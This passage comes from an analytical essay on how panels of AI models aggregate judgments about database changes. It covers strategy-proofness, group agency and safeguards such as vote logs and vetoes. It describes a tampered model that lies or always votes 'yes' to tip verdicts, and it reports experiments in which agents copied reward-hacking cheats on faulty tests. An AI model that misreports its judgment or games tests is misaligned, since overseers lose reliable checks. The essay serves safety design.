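Numerical panels have the same weakness. In the GDP example, suppose the program multiplies the median output per worker by the median number of workers to get €2,756 billion. Forecaster 1 believes that GDP will be €2,900 billion. This forecaster can raise the panel's GDP figure to about that level by reporting 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million, but doing so moves the panel's workforce figure further from the forecaster's honest estimate.

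### Errors, lies and hidden aims

A model that misreads the test log and sincerely reports "untested" has the same effect as A's lie. A team looking for the cause can find a model that often misreads logs by testing it on changes with known answers, but a model that lies only when the vote is close may pass the same test.

The results on strategy-proofness also assume that a judge wants the panel to share its judgment. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but would pay higher taxes if the panel said so. With such a motive, even a dictator, whose judgment alone decides the result, has a reason to lie. Someone who tampers with a model may also want it to approve changes regardless of how it assesses them. For such a model, it is more useful to ask how far its answers can move the result than whether the rule is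 strategy-proof.

The table shows the effect of one model that gives the same answer to every question. The other two are each 80% accurate on each premise and err independently.

| | All three work normally | One always says "yes" | One always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes with one fault approved** | | | |
| Premise voting | 9.3% | 34.6% | 2.6% |
| Conclusion voting | 6.9% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
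| Veto rule | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0% |
| **Sound changes refused** | | | |
| Premise voting | 19.7% | 7.8% | 59.0% |
| Conclusion voting | 29.5% | 13.0% | 59.0% |
| Veto rule | 73.8% | 59.0% | 100% |

One model that always votes "yes" nearly quadruples the rate at which premise voting approves faulty changes. Conclusion voting is only slightly safer. The veto rule holds up well against this fault, but under that rule one model that always votes "no" stops all work. That is probably the better failure for a system that could destroy records, since a complete halt is easy to notice.

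The effect is smaller in a larger panel. With nine models, one that always outputs "yes" raises premise voting's approvals of faulty changes from 1.9% to 5.6%.

### Who can force a verdict and who can only block one

One model can force every verdict only if it is an orchestrator that decides alone. The other models then have no influence, so they gain nothing by lying. The orchestrator also gains nothing by lying if its goal is for the panel to adopt its own judgment.

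When a group decides questions in a fixed order, a judge can give up an early question to win a later one. In List's budget example, the government that decided on taxes first had no room left for more defence spending. The member who wanted to spend more on both health care and defence could have voted against more health care spending to leave room for defence.

List proves that if the honest votes would produce the same record in every order, no single judge can gain by lying, provided it prefers records closer to its own view. A program can't confirm that this condition holds by checking the majority answers for conflicts, because it has only the reported votes. Once A reports that the change was untested, the majorities are "untested", "can be undone" and "may not be applied", which fit the policy. A system that refers conflicts to an engineer would have referred the honest votes, but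 after the lie it refuses the change without referral.

Whoever sets the order still has more power than any voter, because in the standing example they can choose among the three possible records without any false votes.

When a system takes the median of its models' scores, one model can move the result only within the gap between the scores on either side of the middle. If two models report 45 and 55, the median stays between those numbers whatever the third reports. Dietrich and List illustrate this with Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 guesses of an ox's weight, where a few guesses of a million pounds wouldn't have changed the median. Taking the median protects only the score, and a single score can't represent every combination of views.

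Whether a judge can manipulate distance-based merging depends on the rule and on what satisfies the judge. Suppose the rule minimises total distance and a judge has a complete set of answers. Everaere and colleagues prove that the judge can't gain by lying if it is satisfied only when the panel adopts exactly that set. It can sometimes gain if it also values a near miss. A rule that gives priority to the most dissatisfied judge is easier to manipulate, even with very few judges.

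A model that cares only about the decision can also gain by misreporting its judgments under the total-distance rule. In the earlier panel of seven, the rule approves the change because C's record has the smallest total distance, 8, compared with 10 each for A's and B's. If one of the models that agree with A rejects everything instead, C's and B's records tie at 9, and the system refuses the change if ties go to refusal.

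Allowing incomplete answers gives a dishonest model more ways to manipulate the result. In Everaere and colleagues' running example, three friends plan a holiday, and each lists every plan they would accept. If all three are honest, the result is a three-way tie that includes a plan Marie dislikes. If she conceals one of the plans she would accept, the rule no longer selects the one she dislikes. Distance-based merging can handle blank answers, but a team worried about strategic reports has a reason to require complete ones.

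Supermajority rules, which let a minority block an answer, resist manipulation because each answer depends only on the votes for it. They lose this resistance if the program also records whatever the accepted answers imply. In the earlier panel of nine, P and Q each passed with seven votes, and the program inferred R. A model that accepts P but rejects R can block that inference by falsely voting against P, which leaves P with six votes, too few to pass, and R undecided.

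The table covers judges that want the panel's answers to match their own.

| Design | What one model can do alone | When a false report can pay |
|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator | The orchestrator decides everything | Never |
| Premise voting | Tip a premise when the others are evenly split | On the conclusion |
| Conclusion voting | Tip the conclusion when the others are evenly split | Never |
| Fixed order | Tip an early question that settles later ones | On later questions |
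| Median score | Move the result between the neighbouring scores | Never |
| Distance-based merging | Tip a close result or create a tie | When the judge values one answer most or would accept a near miss |
| Supermajority | Block an answer that has no votes to spare | Only if the program adds implied answers |
| Veto rule | Block any "yes" | Never |

### When models see one another's work

All these comparisons hold the other models' answers fixed. A bad model can change more if the others read its work before they answer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

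Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

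Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

These results undermine the assumption that one bad model affects only one vote. Suppose one of nine models gives a bad answer and each of the others may independently copy it. At the 34% copying rate Vaid found after the AI reviewer's rejections, the bad answer wins a majority 27% of the time. At the 94% rate for accepted cheats, it almost always wins. Adding models no longer dilutes the fault, because each new model may copy it.

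These rates probably don't apply to a panel that judges database changes. Vaid's agents had something to gain from copying, since the cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest work couldn't pass. Every task was a programming problem with such a test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But the experiments held the task fixed while varying what agents saw, so they are strong evidence that seeing a cheat led agents to copy it.

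If the models can't see each other's answers until all have voted, a faulty model can control only its own vote. Designs that need a shared record, such as those that use a fixed order or an orchestrator that reads reports, can't separate the models as completely.

In those designs, the timing of checks matters. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated if the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, and 20% did if it hadn't. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. The database panel would therefore check a finding such as "tested" against the test log before other models can read it as settled. Nobody has tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record, instead of labelling it, would stop the copying.

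## Decisions that none of the component models supports

A panel can approve something that all its models reject, even if every model is honest and answers without seeing the others' work. Suppose the team adds a third requirement to its policy, that someone with the right permissions authorised the change (T), so that R holds exactly when P, Q and T all do. Suppose also that each model rejects a different one of these three requirements.

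| | P: tested | Q: can be undone | T: authorised | R: may be applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Model C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Under premise voting, the system accepts all three premises, derives R and applies the change. Model C agreed with that decision in the running example, but here no model does, because each rejects a different premise and the other two outvote it on that premise.

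List and Pettit made this point with their workplace-safety case, which adds a third condition to the pay-rise example. The conditions are that the danger of electrocution is serious, that the safety measure would work, and that the workers can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers rejects a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise, but a majority vote on each condition commits them to giving it up.

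Overruling a unanimous view takes at least three majority decisions, as in the earlier budget example, where every member of the government opposed the tax rise. The original checklist therefore can't produce such a case.

Distance-based merging leads to rejection of this change because approval would overrule one vote on each premise and three on R, a total of 6, while adopting any one model's record would overrule only 4. The three models' records tie, but all of them reject R. If the panel instead decides the propositions in a fixed order starting with R, it unanimously rejects R, accepts the next two premises and infers that the last one is false. Of the 24 possible orders, only the six that put R last lead to approval.

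Overruled unanimity is rare on short checklists but fairly common on long ones. If three models are each 80% accurate on each requirement and err independently, it happens to 1.3% of the changes that meet all three requirements. With ten requirements and 90% accuracy, it happens to 12.9% of the changes that meet all ten. In these cases the panel is right and every model is wrong, so unanimous opposition doesn't prove that the decision is a mistake, but it is a reason for caution. If the models are 80% accurate and half of all changes meet each requirement, independently of the others, a change with the votes in the table has only a 51% chance of meeting all three.

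### Views that belong to the group

List and Pettit built a theory of *group agency* on cases like this one. The theory holds that a company or a court can be an agent in its own right, without any mind beyond those of its members. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues for this view roughly as follows.

1. A group with a purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it, and over time these build up into a record.
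2. Sooner or later the record settles a new question, and the members' votes on that question may go the other way.
3. A group that lets such contradictions stand can't serve its purpose well, since the actions based on them work against each other. It also loses the trust of members and outsiders.
4. The group therefore has to keep its record consistent, even if that means overruling its members' current votes.

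Pettit calls the last step "collectivizing reason". A group that does this forms beliefs, revises them when they conflict and acts on them over time, as Pettit expects an agent to do. A crowd doesn't behave this way, and a group that adopts the majority view on each occasion may not either. Pettit grants that a group is an unusual agent, since it has no senses of its own and makes judgments only on the narrow matters relevant to its purpose.

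Under the theory, the group's views still depend on its members' views. In the table, the panel's view of R depends on the rule and the models' answers to all four questions, not just their answers on R. If all three models had rejected every premise, they would still have voted three to none against R, but the panel would have refused the change instead of approving it.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares such groups with machines. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Companies and some AI systems fit this definition, and List suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. The argument for treating such entities as agents is that we can't explain their behaviour well otherwise. Economists, for example, explain what a firm does by treating it as pursuing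 profit. Workers on strike don't form an agent by this standard, even though they act together, because the agency remains with the individual workers.

A panel of models that checks one database change hardly qualifies as an agent, but a system that stores its verdicts, reuses them and acts on them for months comes closer. If such a system causes harm, an investigator may find that none of its models approved the action. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. The second condition looks much easier to check.

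### Is a consistent system safer?

Suppose a panel that manages a database adopts three positions over several weeks:

- Security fixes must go live within a day.
- The database must never go offline.
- Testing a security fix within a day means taking the database offline.

Suppose three models vote on whether security fixes must meet a deadline, whether the database must stay online, and whether these two requirements leave no time for testing. Each proposition passes by two votes to one, with a different model voting against each. All three models support testing every fix. The first supports waiting past the deadline, the second supports taking the database offline, and the third votes that there is time to test under both requirements. But the three propositions that passed together commit the system to applying security fixes untested.

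If the panel votes on each question separately, it also records a unanimous decision that fixes need testing, so whether the system tests a fix depends on which entries the deployment agent looks up. If the program instead lets earlier decisions bind later ones, the system applies every fix without testing it.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes the worry that this raises for AI safety, which is that several simple AI systems might accidentally combine into a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member. Someone with this worry could see the contradictory record as protection, because on Pettit's account a group that tolerates contradictions can't pursue any purpose effectively, including a harmful one.

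Incoherence is a poor safeguard. An incoherent system still acts. A single untested fix can destroy records, and the operators can't predict which one will. A consistent system repeats the same mistake, so a team can find it by running a few test cases and then change the rule. But it also sticks to a bad policy until somebody intervenes. Consistency therefore seems the better choice if people regularly review what the system does, and a doubtful one otherwise.

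### The objection that group views are a by-product

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the impossibility theorems but draws a different conclusion from them. We can learn what a person intends by asking, because people have special access to their own attitudes. A group can't report its own attitudes this way, so to find out what a court intends, we have to apply the rule that turns the judges' votes into a ruling. Every group view we can identify is therefore a product of some rule. Since no rule short of dictatorship always gives consistent results while meeting the theorems' other conditions, Flanagan concludes that group agency isn't wholly rational.

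List and Pettit describe a procedure that looks less mechanical, in which members take a "straw vote" on which judgment to revise when the group's judgments conflict. The group in effect reconsiders the matter. Flanagan answers that courts don't do this, and that such a vote is just another rule. The vote can also produce a Condorcet cycle when there are three or more possible revisions, and the database example has four: reversing P, Q, T or the rejection of R. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) argue that the axioms behind the theory aren't a natural description of groups in general.

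Flanagan's objection is especially strong for AI panels because the aggregation rule is a few lines of code. Anyone who has the votes can compute the record without asking what the panel believes. Unlike a court, an orchestrator can describe the system's intentions in the first person, but its description is only one model's interpretation of the record.

The reply is that a view can guide action however it arose. Pettit notes that human minds also consist of material that isn't inherently mental, and sees no reason to deny agency to a group that behaves as an agent does. List's test leads to a similar conclusion, because an outsider who saw only which security fixes went live would predict the system best by treating it as an agent that puts speed and uptime ahead of testing. This reply seems good enough for safety purposes, where the system's conduct is what matters. Flanagan's point remains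 useful when something goes wrong, because the rule is the place to look for the cause.

### Measuring whether a group acts as one

Jørgensen and colleagues give a mathematical version of List's kind of test. They count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, which treats the group as one rational agent with a goal, correctly predicts what the group does and how it responds to changes. One of their examples is a learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims to maximise the reward itself, but in a one-step version of the system, the two together provably behave like a single agent that does.

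They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens voted on how much their own country should pollute, and the total pollution affected everyone. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as a single agent. They compared its predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution levels would stay the same.

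| How each country decided | Error of the baseline | Error when each country is one agent | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| One citizen chosen at random | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

A country behaved much like one agent when it used the median, but not when it picked a random dictator. This supports the idea that a steadier decision rule makes a group more predictable and more agent-like. It also shows that a group can be consistent on each occasion without behaving like one agent, since every random dictator could have perfectly consistent preferences. But the citizens were simple formulas rather than language models, and Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept.

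One proven result is that a group is at most trivially an agent if none of its parts would change its way of responding when the rest of the system changed. The proof assumes that the simpler model of the group keeps enough detail about what the group responds to. AI models with frozen weights may come close to meeting the first condition, while models that a developer trains together probably don't. But a panel could meet that condition and still apply untested fixes every week, so the absence of collective agency doesn't make a system's decisions acceptable to any of its components.

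*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for collective structure in groups of language models. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's choices and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react to this feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to react differently from one another.

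Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error, and found measurable predictive value only under the third prompt. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts, so measuring success alone would not have revealed the change in how the groups worked.

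The evidence comes from one game, and Riedl cautions that such collective structure doesn't imply sophisticated thought. On another measure, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed a test that 5% should pass by chance, so the case for collective structure there depends on pooling the groups.

### Behaviour that tests of single models miss

Groups of models can also reach conclusions that their members would not have reached alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), simulated agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. Both agents gained points if their words matched and lost points if they didn't. The researchers took the agents' choice probabilities from four language models and ran the game 1,000 times for each of eleven word pairs, with 24 copies of one model in each group.

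Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that the single model already had, sometimes developed one where the model had none, and sometimes reversed the model's preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The four models had nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT or Llama agents on "his". Larger groups were more predictable, and above some size a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test with a few agents may not show what a large deployment will do.

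Discussion can also shift models' moral judgments. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for the greater good. Copies of each model rated the dilemmas alone or discussed them in pairs or groups of three for six rounds. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit others, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. All six models shifted in this direction, though GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect.

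Human groups shift in the same direction because they become more sensitive to consequences, whereas the models became either less sensitive to norms or more impartial between strangers and people close to them. A developer therefore can't assume that a panel of models will behave the same way as a human committee for the same reasons.

Discussion can also lose facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) had a group of agents discuss uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given the full story. The group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of them. Part of this may be chance, since the single model had judged every selected case correctly, so the group could not do better, and a single model might also have missed some on a second attempt. The result still shows that a correct component doesn't guarantee a correct system.

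In these experiments, unlike in the overruled panel, most members support the final answer by the end, but testing each member alone wouldn't have predicted that answer.

Vaid's experiments on cheating show that one sentence in a prompt can change how agents behave. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the gap to a sentence in the teams' prompt, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. A test of the whole system therefore needs the same instructions, shared records and number of agents as the deployed version. It should also include cases with known answers that each model has attempted alone.

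### A veto on unanimous rejection

A team can program its system to block any action that every model rejects. In the example with three premises, this *unanimity veto* stops the change. But if the system applies the veto by recording "no" on R, the record contains P, Q, T and not-R, which the policy forbids. No record can keep all three majority findings, respect the unanimous rejection and obey the policy. The team therefore has to decide what else the system does when the veto applies.

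| Response | Record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record "no" on R and change nothing else | Contradictory | Other agents may still act on P, Q and T |
| Record "no" on R and reverse one premise | Consistent | The choice of premise is arbitrary |
| Record "no" on R and reopen the premises | Consistent but incomplete | The refusal has no recorded reason |
| Keep "yes" on R and place a separate hold on the action | Consistent and complete | Every agent must check for holds |

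The last response seems best for the database. R means only that the policy permits the change, so the system can still decline to make it. It can then hold the change and send the case to an engineer with the findings intact.

The benefit of the veto depends on the length of the checklist. The table assumes three models with independent errors and treats a held change as not approved.

| | Three requirements, 80% accuracy | Ten requirements, 90% accuracy |
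|---|---|---|
| Sound changes approved without the veto | 71.9% | 75.3% |
| Sound changes approved with the veto | 70.7% | 62.4% |
| Changes with one fault approved without the veto | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Changes with one fault approved with the veto | 8.0% | 1.6% |

If sound changes and changes with one fault are equally common, the veto stops four sound changes for every faulty one on the short checklist and about 22 on the long checklist. With ten requirements, even a fairly accurate model is likely to report at least one fault in a sound change. These mistaken holds do little harm if an engineer can clear them in minutes, but they do much more if a hold amounts to a refusal.

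The veto also offers little protection against a bad component, since a single model that accepts everything disables it. It has no effect when two of three models oppose a change, as in the running example.

Raising the threshold for premises can guarantee that at least one model supports the panel's decision, without creating a contradiction. If each of three premises needs more than two thirds of the votes, at least one model must accept all three, and therefore R, by the earlier argument about counting dissenters. With ten premises, however, each would need more than nine tenths of the votes, and the panel would leave many questions open.

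### A log of every vote

The program can reveal overruled unanimity by storing each model's answer to every question, including R, which premise voting doesn't otherwise ask about. For the change in the example, the log would show a 2–1 vote on each of the three premises and a 0–3 vote on the conclusion. *DiscernBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work within institutional rules, supports this kind of record by recommending that evaluations examine how a system passes on, suppresses or unevenly weights intermediate judgments, as well as the final answer.

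If the models talk to one another, a log of their final votes should also include the answer that each model gave before it saw any others. After discussion, a group like those that Keshmirian and colleagues tested may appear to agree on something that its members rated less acceptable when asked alone.

When decisions build up over time, the program should also ask the models for their own views on any answer it infers from earlier decisions, and store those views. In the security example, the three positions each passed two to one, weeks apart, and none of those entries looks alarming. The entry for "apply this fix untested" would show that the earlier decisions imply it and that all three models reject it.
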